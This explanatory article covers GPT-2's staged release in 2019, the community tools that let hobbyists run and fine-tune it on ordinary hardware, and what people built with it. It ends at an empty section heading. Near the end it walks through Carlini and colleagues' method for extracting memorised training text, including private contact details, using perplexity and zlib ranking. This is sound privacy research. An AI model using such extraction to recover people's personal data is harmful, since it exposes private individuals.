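# Community Tools and Local Copies of GPT-2: What They Enabled and the Misuse Concerns They Raised

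## What was GPT-2, and what did OpenAI hold back?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text and can write by doing so repeatedly. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. The company then published the model in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. Independent developers made each size easy to run on their own machines, retrain on texts of their choice and share. Two student efforts set out to copy the largest size while OpenAI was still withholding it. Since November 2019 anyone has been able to download all four.

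### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes a test in which the model received a few sample questions and answers, followed by a new question. After "Who wrote the book the origin of species?" GPT-2 answered "Charles Darwin", with a probability of 83.4%. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, it answered "California", with a probability of 59.2%, although the correct answer is Alaska. Both figures estimate how likely the text is to come next, and the procedure does not check whether the answer is true.

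To write something longer, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here each s is a token, and the vertical bar means "given that these came before". GPT-2 can use at most 1,024 tokens of context, so anything further back has no direct influence on the next token. The user also controls how random the choice of each token is. In the instructions for its code, OpenAI suggested choosing only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, a method called top-k sampling.

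The model computes the probabilities from the input and a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. The trained parameters, also called the model's weights, are then saved in a file. Most of the argument over GPT-2 was about this file. Anyone who has it and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic can run the model without asking permission.

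Fine-tuning means training a model's finished weights further on a smaller set of texts to change its style or subject. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to get a version that wrote product reviews for a given star rating and category. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, that adapting a trained model often takes less data and computing power than training one from scratch.

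### Training data and abilities

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection it built for the purpose. Radford and colleagues wanted prose on as many subjects as possible, but the big public archives of the web contain many unintelligible pages. So they used votes on Reddit, a discussion site, as a filter. They collected every outbound link that had earned at least three "karma" (roughly, net votes from other users), about 45 million links, and extracted the text. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. No link was newer than December 2017.

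The web is full of quiz questions, translated quotations and articles that end with a summary. A program that predicts such text well enough will, in effect, answer questions, translate and summarise. The paper's main claim was that GPT-2 had begun to do this without training for any particular task. The largest version beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which depends on much earlier text. GPT-2 got 63.2% right, compared with a previous record of 59.2% and human scores above 95%.

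GPT-2 did poorly on more practical tasks. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for a short summary) to the end of a news article, it produced what looked like a summary but scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The paper's first author, Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the same questions, and a footnote gives his score as both 17 and 14.

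OpenAI was worried about the text GPT-2 could write. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model, GPT-2 could match the style and subject of a user's text and continue it coherently for a page or more. On familiar topics, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did much worse on technical or obscure ones. It also tended to repeat itself, change the subject abruptly and describe impossible events, such as fires burning under water. In later notes to users, OpenAI warned that the text often contained subtle errors that a quick reader would miss, and recommended labelling it as synthetic before sharing it widely.

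GPT-2 is very weak by the standards of late 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put GPT-2's time horizon on software tasks at two seconds. That is slightly less than the three seconds or so a person needs to say which of four file names belongs to a shell script. The same study put o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at about 110 minutes, some 3,300 times as long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

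Training has also become cheap. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that the original training run took a week on 32 specialised chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 he could spend about three hours and $73 to train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2 on the same data. They differ in the number of parameters, and the larger ones generally write more coherently. Solaiman and colleagues gave this as the reason for releasing them in stages. They reasoned that a larger model is presumably also more useful to someone with bad intentions, and that experience with a small model can inform the decision about the next. The dates below come from their timeline, and the early names and test scores come from Radford and colleagues.

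| Release (2019) | Size | Early name | LAMBADA accuracy | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | 46.0% | Code for generating text; the technical paper |
| May | 355M | 345M | 55.5% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of WebText; a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
| August | 774M | 762M | 60.1% | First version of the report; a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
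| November | 1.5B | 1542M | 63.2% | Updated report; a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The double names confuse many readers of the early sources. "117M" and "124M" are the same model, and so are "345M" and "355M". By August 2019 OpenAI had noticed that its original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error", and it corrected the labels. It did not say what the error was, but the paper gives enough dimensions to recalculate the count for the smallest model. Each of the 50,257 tokens has its own list of 768 numbers, which makes 38.6 million parameters. The twelve layers hold about 7.1 million each, or 85 million together. Another 0.8 million encode the position of each token in the text, which brings the total to 124 million.

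The meaning of the name GPT-2 changed over time. In February 2019 OpenAI used it only for the 1.5B model and called the small one a "smaller version". OpenAI therefore wrote in the notes to its code that it had not yet released GPT-2, even though it had released a working small model. People later used the name for all four sizes.

### What OpenAI published in February 2019

In February, OpenAI released the weights of the 124M model along with sampling code, which loads the weights and generates text, either from scratch or by continuing a prompt. It also released samples from the 1.5B model so that outsiders could at least read its output.

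OpenAI kept back the larger weights, the WebText dataset and the training code. Outsiders therefore could not run the better models, and to reproduce them they had to collect millions of web pages using the method in the paper, write a training program and pay for the computing. Without the training code, people also had no official way to fine-tune even the 124M model, though outside programmers soon wrote their own code for this.

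OpenAI eventually released all the weights. The timeline in Solaiman and colleagues lists the release of only a portion of WebText and no release of the training code.

### What OpenAI feared, and what it wanted from the delay

OpenAI named four possible malicious uses in its announcement: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick the recipient into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a language model could lower the cost by producing such text in bulk and, as the review generator had shown, tailoring it to order. OpenAI also pointed out that political actors were already using fake accounts and teams of trolls, and that faked images, audio and video were improving at the same time. It concluded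 that readers would have to become more sceptical of text they found online.

In the same post, OpenAI listed uses it welcomed, including writing assistants, more capable dialogue programs and better speech recognition. It was weighing these against the risk of misuse. It described the decision to withhold as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI acknowledged in its February post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish its results. It expected the delay to limit the number of organisations that could do so at first, and to give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Biologists and computer security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish findings that could do harm, and the company thought AI researchers would need to have the same argument. It hoped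 GPT-2 would serve as a case study, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" only in May, in an update to the same post. It defined the phrase as the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects after each stage. In deciding whether to release the 355M model, OpenAI said it had considered how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human effort this took, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and what people were already doing with the small model. It judged the 355M model riskier than the 124M but substantially less risky than the 1.5B. It also believed that many actors could already train a system about as capable as the 355M model.

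In August, OpenAI intended to release the largest model "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change this. By the time it released the model in November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI went through with the last stage anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. In the final report, Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that nine months had given the general public some time to learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

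While the public waited, a few outside researchers had access to the larger models under contract. OpenAI began sharing the two largest sizes in May, and by August it had four partner institutions, each with its own topic:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism explored how extremists could misuse GPT-2.
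- The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

Some partners received the model itself, some a secure interface for generating text, and some both. Under the terms summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, could not pass it to anyone else, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

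## How did developers run and retrain GPT-2 on ordinary hardware?

From February 2019, anyone could download the 124M model, while only a few institutions had contracts for the larger ones. OpenAI's code could generate text but not retrain the model. To use it, people had to install the programming language Python and Google's neural network framework TensorFlow, then work from a command line. By September, someone with little technical background could retrain the model in a web browser, for free, in under an hour.

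### Shepperd's fork

OpenAI turned down requests for fine-tuning code, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern recounts in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019). Neil Shepperd, an independent programmer, supplied such code in a fork, a modified and separately maintained copy of a software project. The fork dates from 3 March 2019, 17 days after OpenAI's announcement, and added a training program that the user starts with a single command naming a text file.

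The program converts the user's text into tokens, then repeatedly trains the model on stretches of 1,024 tokens taken from random places in the text. Every so often it prints a sample of the model's output, so that the user can see the style change, and saves the new weights to disk.

The program reports its progress as the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Gwern retrained the 124M model on about three million lines of old poetry. After an hour or two the average loss was 3.62, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.62, or 2.7%, for the right token. Overnight the loss fell to about 2.31, which raised that probability to 10%. Both losses were measured on the training poems, so some of the gain could be memorisation.

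OpenAI's code ignored misspelt options without warning, so a user could train for hours with the wrong settings. Shepperd's default learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was too high for the poetry, and Gwern had to edit the source code to lower it. Gwern had no advice beyond "good luck" for readers whose graphics cards would not work with TensorFlow. Training without a graphics card was possible, but at least 20 times slower.

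Other programmers made some of this easier. Shepperd's fork had itself been forked 443 times by January 2025. One of those forks, by RubbaBoy, reduced the setup to a single command that takes a model size and the name of a text file, then downloads and installs everything else.

### Free GPUs and gpt-2-simple

The graphics card was the main obstacle for most beginners. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, can do thousands of multiplications at once, and training a neural network consists largely of multiplications. Google Colaboratory, or Colab, lets anyone with a Google account use a GPU for free. The user works in a notebook, a web page that combines explanations with pieces of code, and runs each piece by pressing a button.

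Notebooks that ran Shepperd's fork on Colab soon appeared. According to one of them, Colab would reset after 12 hours, so users should copy their weights to Google Drive after 10 or 11 hours, then restart and continue from the saved copy.

Max Woolf, a programmer who publishes as minimaxir, had earlier written a popular tool for training an older type of text generator. Woolf waited for someone to do the same for GPT-2. After some months nobody had, so Woolf wrote gpt-2-simple. It is a wrapper, software that puts simple commands around someone else's code, in this case mainly Shepperd's. The instructions for Woolf's *gpt-2-simple* need four commands:

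- `download_gpt2` fetches the weights.
- `start_tf_sess` starts TensorFlow.
- `finetune` trains the model on a text file.
- `generate` writes new text in the resulting style.

Users could switch from the smaller GPT-2 model to the larger one by changing the model name from "124M" to "355M". Woolf recommended the smaller model for most purposes and the larger one for people with more than 10 megabytes of text. His Colab notebook already contained the commands, so users only had to upload a file, fill in its name and press play.

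The default setting of 1,000 training steps took about 45 minutes, and Woolf found this enough for a distinct style to emerge. Each step used one stretch of 1,024 tokens, so the whole run covered about a million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what WebText contains. This was enough because the model could already produce fluent English and only needed adjusting.

OpenAI had worried about people producing text in bulk. Users of gpt-2-simple could do this by setting the total number of texts and the number to generate at once. Colab's GPUs could generate up to 20 in parallel, and the program saved them all to one file. Woolf also added a method for short texts such as headlines, because GPT-2 otherwise kept going until it reached the length limit. The user put one marker at the start of every training text and another at the end. The model learned to reproduce the markers, and the program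 extracted the text between them.

Solaiman and colleagues considered easy interfaces dangerous in themselves because they can let unskilled people do harm they otherwise couldn't. They compared such interfaces to LOIC, a simple program for knocking websites offline. Woolf wanted AI text generation to be accessible, and predicted that people would use GPT-2 more for "crazy erotica" than for fake news.

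The tool still required patience and some judgement, because even a well-trained model did not write good text every time. Woolf pointed out that one of OpenAI's own showcase examples had taken 25 tries. When he retrained GPT-2 on 16,000 popular question titles from Reddit, some of the new titles were very close to existing ones. GPT-2 also worked badly in Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, because OpenAI had built its list of tokens around English.

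Users could export the finished model to Google Drive, download it and run it anywhere. Google could have blocked this kind of work on its free GPUs at any time, but that would not have affected the models people had already downloaded.

### PyTorch, iPhones and ordinary processors

Shepperd and Woolf both built on OpenAI's TensorFlow code. A version for PyTorch, a rival framework that many researchers preferred, appeared even sooner. Hugging Face, then a chatbot start-up in New York, had been rewriting other laboratories' language models for PyTorch since November 2018. According to its change log, *Releases*, it added the small GPT-2 on 18 February 2019, four days after OpenAI's announcement. The package combined OpenAI's weights with code adapted from OpenAI's and included examples of fine-tuning, according to Synced's *PyTorch Reimplementation of OpenAI GPT-2 Small Model Released* (2019).

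Hugging Face quickly added OpenAI's later GPT-2 releases. The file history of *gpt2-large* (2019) shows that it added the 774M weights on 21 August, and that of *gpt2-xl* (2019) shows that it added the 1.5B weights on 5 November, the day OpenAI published them. The change log also records a script for fine-tuning GPT-2, released with the 774M model.

Hugging Face's 2019 manual, *Repository of pre-trained NLP Transformer models*, describes a library that downloads a model's weights when a program loads the model by a short name, such as "gpt2". The same method worked for about 30 sets of weights from several laboratories, so a programmer who had built something around another model could often switch to GPT-2 by changing a few words.

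In June 2019 Hugging Face began working on a version of the 124M model for the iPhone. Its *Swift Core ML implementations of Transformers* (2019) includes a script that converts the weights to Core ML, Apple's format for running models on its devices. It also includes code that turns text into tokens and back, and a demonstration app that generates text on the phone without contacting a server. The weights take up half a gigabyte, a lot for a phone at the time. A user reported that the app crashed on an iPhone X, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects.

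Hugging Face also made a lighter model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. The company advertised its *DistilGPT-2 model checkpoint* as 37% smaller than the original and twice as fast, and said it ran smoothly on an iPhone 7, a 2016 phone.

Fabrice Bellard, the programmer behind the video software FFmpeg, ran GPT-2 without a GPU or any other special chip. Willison (2024), in *21st November 2024*, quotes a July 2019 page about Text Synth, Bellard's website for completing text with GPT-2. The program ran on four cores of an ordinary server processor and wrote 40 words a second for a single user, about ten times as fast as most people read. Bellard wrote it in plain C, which gives the programmer close control over the machine. OpenAI had released only the 124M and 355M models by then, so Text Synth must have used one of those. Bellard later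 offered the software for download, free for non-commercial use but without the source code.

An ordinary processor can run GPT-2 because generating text takes far less computation than training a model. Each new token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 250 million operations for the smallest GPT-2. Four processor cores can do that in a few thousandths of a second.

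### How much memory each size needs

Whether a given machine could handle a given size depended mostly on memory. To run GPT-2, the computer has to hold all of its parameters. OpenAI's files use 4 bytes for each, so:

memory to run ≈ parameters × 4 bytes

The largest model has 1,558 million parameters, which need 6.2 GB at 4 bytes each. A log that a user posted in reply to the programmer kinoc confirms this. It shows that TensorFlow counted 5,941.82 MiB of parameters in the 1.5B model, or 6.23 billion bytes.

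Fine-tuning takes much more, because the program must store three further numbers for every parameter. One is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. The other two belong to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into actual changes. Adam, the default in Shepperd's code, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. With the parameter itself, that makes four numbers of 4 bytes each:

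memory to fine-tune ≈ parameters × 16 bytes + activations

Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which the program reuses to compute the gradients. Their size depends on the length of the text and how many texts the program processes at once, so the table leaves them out.

| Size | Run at 4 bytes | Run at 2 bytes | Fine-tune with Adam, before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
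| 124M | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB | 2.0 GB |
| 355M | 1.4 GB | 0.7 GB | 5.7 GB |
| 774M | 3.1 GB | 1.5 GB | 12.4 GB |
| 1.5B | 6.2 GB | 3.1 GB | 24.9 GB |

*Fine-Tuning GPT-2 on a Single GPU*, a later tutorial by djliden for the smallest model, gives the same memory figure of about 2 GB plus activations.

The 2-byte column is for half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. This halves the memory and tends to make the model faster, since the chip has fewer bytes to fetch, but the numbers keep only about three significant digits and cannot exceed 65,504. Gwern reports that GPT-2's code used a very large number to mark tokens as highly unlikely, and that this number overflowed in half precision. The program then picked token 0, an exclamation mark, every time, so the model's entire output was "!!!".

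### Checking the arithmetic against the Clover Edition

AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game from late 2019, ran on a fine-tuned copy of the 1.5B model. The game's instructions recommended a graphics card with at least 12 GB of memory and warned that each turn could otherwise take a couple of minutes or more. Players then made a fork, the Clover Edition, which used Hugging Face's PyTorch code and could run the model in half precision.

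In full precision, the Clover Edition needed more than 8 GB of graphics memory. In half precision it needed more than 4 GB, the minimum that cloveranon, in *Clover Edition*, gives for the 1.5B model. Both figures are somewhat above the table's 6.2 and 3.1 GB. Part of the difference is a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the program keeps to avoid calculating them again for each new token. The 1.5B model has 48 layers and stores two lists of 1,600 numbers per token in each. With the full 1,024 tokens, this comes to:

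48 × 2 × 1,600 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.6 GB

That brings the totals to about 6.9 GB in full precision and 3.4 GB in half precision. PyTorch's overhead and other temporary results account for the rest.

The saving let many gaming computers run the largest GPT-2. In *AiDungeon2-Docker-ROCm*, StarGate01 ran the half-precision model on an AMD graphics card with 8 GB of memory and got replies within a few seconds. Players without a suitable card could use the computer's main processor, which took 30 to 90 seconds per reply, a speed Cloveranon called "slow but usable".

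The table gives the minimum memory needed, and software that uses memory less efficiently could need far more. After the 1.5B model was released, Woolf warned in his Colab notebook that it would not work at all on a K80, one of Colab's free GPUs, even though a K80 has 12 GB of memory.

### Why the larger models resisted fine-tuning

In September 2019 Woolf reported that fine-tuning the 124M model strained consumer graphics cards, that the 355M model needed memory-saving techniques even on server GPUs, and that the 774M model would not fit on those GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 774M model needs 12.4 GB before activations. That is too much for a K80, but a T4, the better of Colab's free GPUs at the time, has 16 GB, so the activations must have taken up the remaining space.

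Gwern's graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti with 11 GB of memory, could train the 124M model on only two stretches of text at a time. The parameters, gradients and optimizer's running averages take up 2 GB of that memory. If two stretches fitted into the remaining 9 GB and three did not, each needed between 3 and 4.5 GB.

Much of the memory used in training goes to attention, the part of the model that compares every token with every other. The 124M model makes 12 sets of comparisons in each of its 12 layers, and each set is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. Storing all the grids once takes 0.6 GB, and training keeps several versions of them. The 774M model has 36 layers with 20 sets each, so storing its grids once takes 3 GB.

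Woolf had tried the standard remedy, gradient checkpointing, in which the program keeps the activations of a few layers, discards the rest and recalculates them when needed. This takes more time but saves a lot of memory, provided the kept layers are well spread out. Shepperd's code kept the activations of just one layer, near the start of the network, which Shepperd noted was a poor choice. In the 774M model, 25 layers came after it, and the program had to hold the activations of all 25 in memory at once when it recalculated them.

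Gwern changed a few lines so that the program kept a result at every layer, and could then train the 774M model on two 1080 Ti cards. The 12.4 GB that Adam needed would not fit on one card, so the run must have either split the load between them or saved memory elsewhere too. Either way, the barrier Woolf reported was partly a software limitation that people could get past on hardware hobbyists already owned.

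### How the limits fell

Programmers tried to reduce each part of the memory needed for training. One way was to change the optimiser. Plain gradient descent doesn't keep Adam's two running averages, so it needs 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16, or 12.5 GB instead of 24.9 GB for the 1.5B model. It also needs a different learning rate, and Shepperd suggested one that had worked in experiments. Before OpenAI released the 1.5B model, sdan, in *Train GPT-2*, prepared a fork for it that used SM3, an optimiser from Google. SM3 saves memory by keeping statistics for whole rows and columns of parameters, while Adam keeps them for each parameter.

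Another approach was to move data off the graphics card. Kinoc fine-tuned the 1.5B model on a single Titan RTX, a 24 GB card for enthusiasts, using an IBM add-on for TensorFlow that swaps data between the card and the computer's main memory during training. The runs lasted days or weeks. But another user with the same card and 64 GB of main memory kept running out of space. A third, with 128 GB, got the 1.5B model to train on a Titan RTX and the 774M model on an RTX 2080, a gaming card with 8 GB.

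Shepperd later added a program that automatically decides which results to keep and which to recalculate. Shepperd used it to fine-tune the 1.5B model on one graphics card, which took slightly less than 12 GB of memory and slowed training very little. The program was tedious to install because part of it was written in Haskell, which few AI programmers use.

People could also borrow bigger machines. Gwern and the programmer Shawn Presser could not fit the 1.5B model on their own GPUs, so they fine-tuned it on a "swarm" of TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, lent by a Google research programme. In 2020 the blogger familiarcycle used a trick to get a larger GPU from Colab, and was soon fine-tuning the 774M model in one session and the 1.5B model in another (*adventures in gpt2 finetuning*).

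Developers then built these techniques into tools for beginners. Woolf replaced gpt-2-simple with aitextgen. According to aitextgen's *Colaboratory Notebooks*, it can fine-tune the 774M model on Colab and turns on gradient checkpointing automatically. SourcePulse's *finetune-gpt2xl* describes a guide to fine-tuning the 1.5B model on a single GPU with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models. Fine-tuning with nanoGPT, a compact training program by Andrej Karpathy, takes two commands, one to prepare the text and one to train the model. According to the documentation on Mintlify, this takes a few minutes for a file of Shakespeare.

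The size of the model held hobbyists back only briefly. When OpenAI released the 774M model in August 2019, the most popular tool could run it but not retrain it, and the same was true of the 1.5B model in November. Determined individuals found ways around this within months. Everyone else had to wait for better software, which developers could write without OpenAI's help.

### Running GPT-2 in 2026

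GPT-2 now runs on practically any computer. The GPT-2 example in ggml, a library for running models on ordinary processors, runs all four sizes without a graphics card. In half precision, the files range from 240 MB to 3.0 GB, in line with the 2-byte column above. On a MacBook with an M1 Pro, a laptop chip from 2021, the smallest model takes 5 milliseconds per token and the largest takes 42. A 100-token reply from the 1.5B model therefore takes about four seconds, whereas players of the Clover Edition waited at least half a minute on a CPU.

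The ggml example can also compress the parameters to 4 bits each, which would shrink the 1.5B model to less than 1 GB. Its developer advises against this for the smaller models, saying they become "completely useless". They have fewer parameters, so rounding errors in each do more damage.

Most people who run models at home use a ready-made application. lukasstraub2's *gpt2-aidungeon2-gguf* offers the 2019 AI Dungeon 2 model in a format that several of these applications can read, with 8 or 16 bits per parameter. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, can download and open the model with a single command. LM Studio and Jan do the same through windows and menus. The 8-bit version needs about 1.6 GB for its parameters, so it fits on a cheap laptop, though the game's makers once recommended a 12 GB graphics card for the model.

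GPT-2 has also become a standard way for programmers to show that a system can run a language model. Willison's *13 posts tagged “gpt-2”* includes a GPT-2 that runs in a web browser and a GPT-2-style model written in about 500 lines of SQL, a language for searching databases. In 2026 the developers behind ANEForge, software for the AI chip in Apple's computers and phones, published a copy of the 124M model, with its weights unaltered, that users can start with three lines of Python.

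## What did people make and study with it?

People could also try GPT-2 without installing anything, because some developers who had downloaded the weights put the model on websites. A visitor's text went to the site owner's server, which ran GPT-2 and sent back a continuation. Because visitors did not receive the weights, they could not retrain the model, look inside it or keep using it after the owner switched it off. Downloadable tools such as gpt-2-simple allowed all three.

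### Writing with GPT-2 in a browser

In early May 2019, Adam King, a machine learning engineer, launched Talk to Transformer, a website that continued any text a visitor began. King enjoyed GPT-2 without needing to know how it worked and thought the general public might too, according to Editor & Publisher's *Look Ahead*. The site ran the 355M model, which OpenAI had released on 3 May. King built the site in about two weeks, so he probably started with the 124M model. The hard parts were handling many visitors at once and showing the text as the model produced it, so that nobody had to wait for the whole passage.

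King meant the site to remain a "very simple toy". He told Editor & Publisher that GPT-2 was a problem for journalism, because it could mass-produce false stories that were hard to recognise as computer-written. Even so, according to Digital Trends, he wrote on his site that he would probably run the full model there if OpenAI released it.

Hugging Face built a site called *Write With Transformer* for writing longer pieces. Users composed a document in the browser and pressed Tab when they wanted the model to suggest what came next, then accepted or dismissed the suggestion. They could also choose the model's size and adjust its "temperature", which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. While OpenAI was still withholding the 1.5B model, Hugging Face listed GPT-2 alongside several other models, including a copy of the 124M model that it had fine-tuned on 60 MB of research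 papers about language processing.

The Allen Institute for AI made GPT-2 Explorer, which displayed the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to possible next words. Solaiman and colleagues listed the tool among the model's early applications, along with a grammar-correction study by the writing-software company Grammarly and an experimental program for answering medical questions. They wrote that the variety of these uses gave OpenAI confidence that larger models would bring further benefits. The list doesn't show how much any of these uses helped.

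A website can also have the visitor's computer download GPT-2's weights and run the model. Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool that Willison (2024) describes, does this in the browser to show how language models work.

### Completing code

Jacob Jackson, a former OpenAI intern, created TabNine, a program that suggests how to complete a line of code. In July 2019, TabNine began offering Deep TabNine, a version based on GPT-2 that was trained on about two million files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The technology news site Synced (2019) reported that Deep TabNine could work out a function's name, inputs and type of result from a description in ordinary English. Jackson calls TabNine the first widely deployed code completion tool to use deep learning.

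A hosted code completion service receives its customers' code, which raises a privacy problem. At launch, companies could license Tabnine's model and run it on their own hardware, according to Packt Hub. Later, individual users could choose between the cloud service and a copy on their own machine. Tabnine said the model had more than 355 million parameters and used up to 1 GB of memory. At 4 bytes per parameter it would need at least 1.4 GB, so the local copy must have stored its parameters more compactly.

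A developer can base a model on GPT-2 by retraining OpenAI's weights or by training the same design from scratch. If TabNine trained from scratch, it needed OpenAI's published description of the model but not the weights.

### Poetry and a forum of bots

After Gwern fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on old poetry, it rhymed and kept to a metre, which users had failed to get the original model to do. Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) describes an earlier failed attempt with the original model, from which the blogger concluded that a program that had never heard a sound could not learn rhyme or metre.

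According to Gwern, the original GPT-2 had not learned poetry well and easily slipped back into prose because WebText presumably contained very little verse. Fine-tuning on 117 MB of poetry addressed both problems. Gwern also trained a version on text in which every line began with a label for its source book, so users could request a certain kind of verse by supplying a label.

The results were uneven. One sample from the first night of training opens with "The sun is gone, and the night is late" and keeps up a seaside scene for many lines, then produces dozens of variations on "With a sorrow never will". Gwern pointed out that a person can choose from any number of machine-written poems, so the selected ones are better than the model's typical output. The poems improved further when Gwern moved to the 355M model in May 2019, and Gwern switched to the 1.5B model after its release.

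The person who compiled the training text had removed lines containing offensive words. Gwern noticed only afterwards that the filter had also removed lines containing "Pakistan" and "homogenous", apparently because each word contains a slur.

More frivolously, the blog AI Weirdness used Woolf's Colab notebook to invent names for cats and for AI systems. An earlier network it had used for cat names had learned from a list of more than 8,000 names but had not been trained on English. GPT-2 had already learned many words that might suit a cat.

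The largest of these projects was r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a Reddit forum, or subreddit, where only bots were supposed to post. A Reddit user called disumbrationist created it. Each bot imitated one subreddit, and for each, disumbrationist collected up to about 500,000 comments and used Shepperd's code to fine-tune a separate copy of the 355M model. The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* found the bots' conversations eerily familiar.

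The bots also had to reply to each other. In the training text, disumbrationist put an identification number at the end of every comment, and the number of the comment it answered at the beginning, so that the model could learn which comments belonged together. To create a thread, the program had one model write a post, passed the post to other models for comments, then passed those comments on for replies. The text usually became less coherent as the replies went deeper.

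In January 2020, disumbrationist replaced the separate models with a single 1.5B model, fine-tuned on comments from all the subreddits together. The project eventually covered 130 subreddits. Separate 355M models for all of them would take up about 185 GB, while the single 1.5B model takes up 6.2 GB.

Other people could make Reddit bots with *ssi bot*, a downloadable kit that includes tools for fine-tuning GPT-2 and a second model that screens for offensive text. Its instructions warn that Reddit has banned bots made with the kit, along with their owners' main accounts, though these bans did not remove the owners' copies of the model.

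### Extracting memorised text

GPT-2 also became a standard subject for research. One question was whether language models memorise their training text, since that is one way to predict the next token. Many researchers believed that large models memorised little, because they performed almost as well on new text as on their training data. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on WebText, its training data, than on text it had not seen.

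Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested this belief on the 1.5B model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third were generated without a prompt. For another third, the model chose tokens very randomly at first, and the randomness fell to a normal level over the first 20 tokens. The rest continued snippets of 5 to 10 tokens from web pages.

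They then looked for passages that GPT-2 found suspiciously easy to predict. Their basic measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, but perplexity can also be low because the text is trivial, such as "I love you" repeated many times. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as how much zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink the passage. Repetitive text compresses well but a random serial number does not, so if GPT-2 predicts a serial number easily, that number was probably in its training data.

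The team selected 1,800 candidate passages and searched for them on the web, and OpenAI checked them against WebText. They found that 604 contained memorised text. The success rate depended heavily on how the passages were generated and selected. Zlib helped pick out 100 passages that continued web snippets, and 67 of these were memorised, compared with 3 of the 100 that perplexity alone picked out from passages with a random start.

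Much of the memorised text was harmless, such as news, software licences and error logs. But 32 passages contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Carlini and colleagues recovered one person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some memorised strings appeared in only one WebText document, although GPT-2 was trained on each document about 12 times. The larger models memorised more than the smaller ones.

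Carlini and colleagues designed this attack for anyone who can send text to a model and see the probabilities it assigns, so it did not require the weights. By then, OpenAI was offering GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through its own servers. Having the weights still made the work easier, because the researchers could generate about 154 million tokens without permission from a provider, which could have limited the number of requests or hidden the probabilities.

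Outsiders had GPT-2's weights but not the full WebText, so they had to rely on web searches and OpenAI's help to confirm what the model had memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) raised the possibility that earlier attacks had recovered much more training text than anyone could verify. It began with models whose weights and training data were both public.

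### Tracing how GPT-2 picks a name

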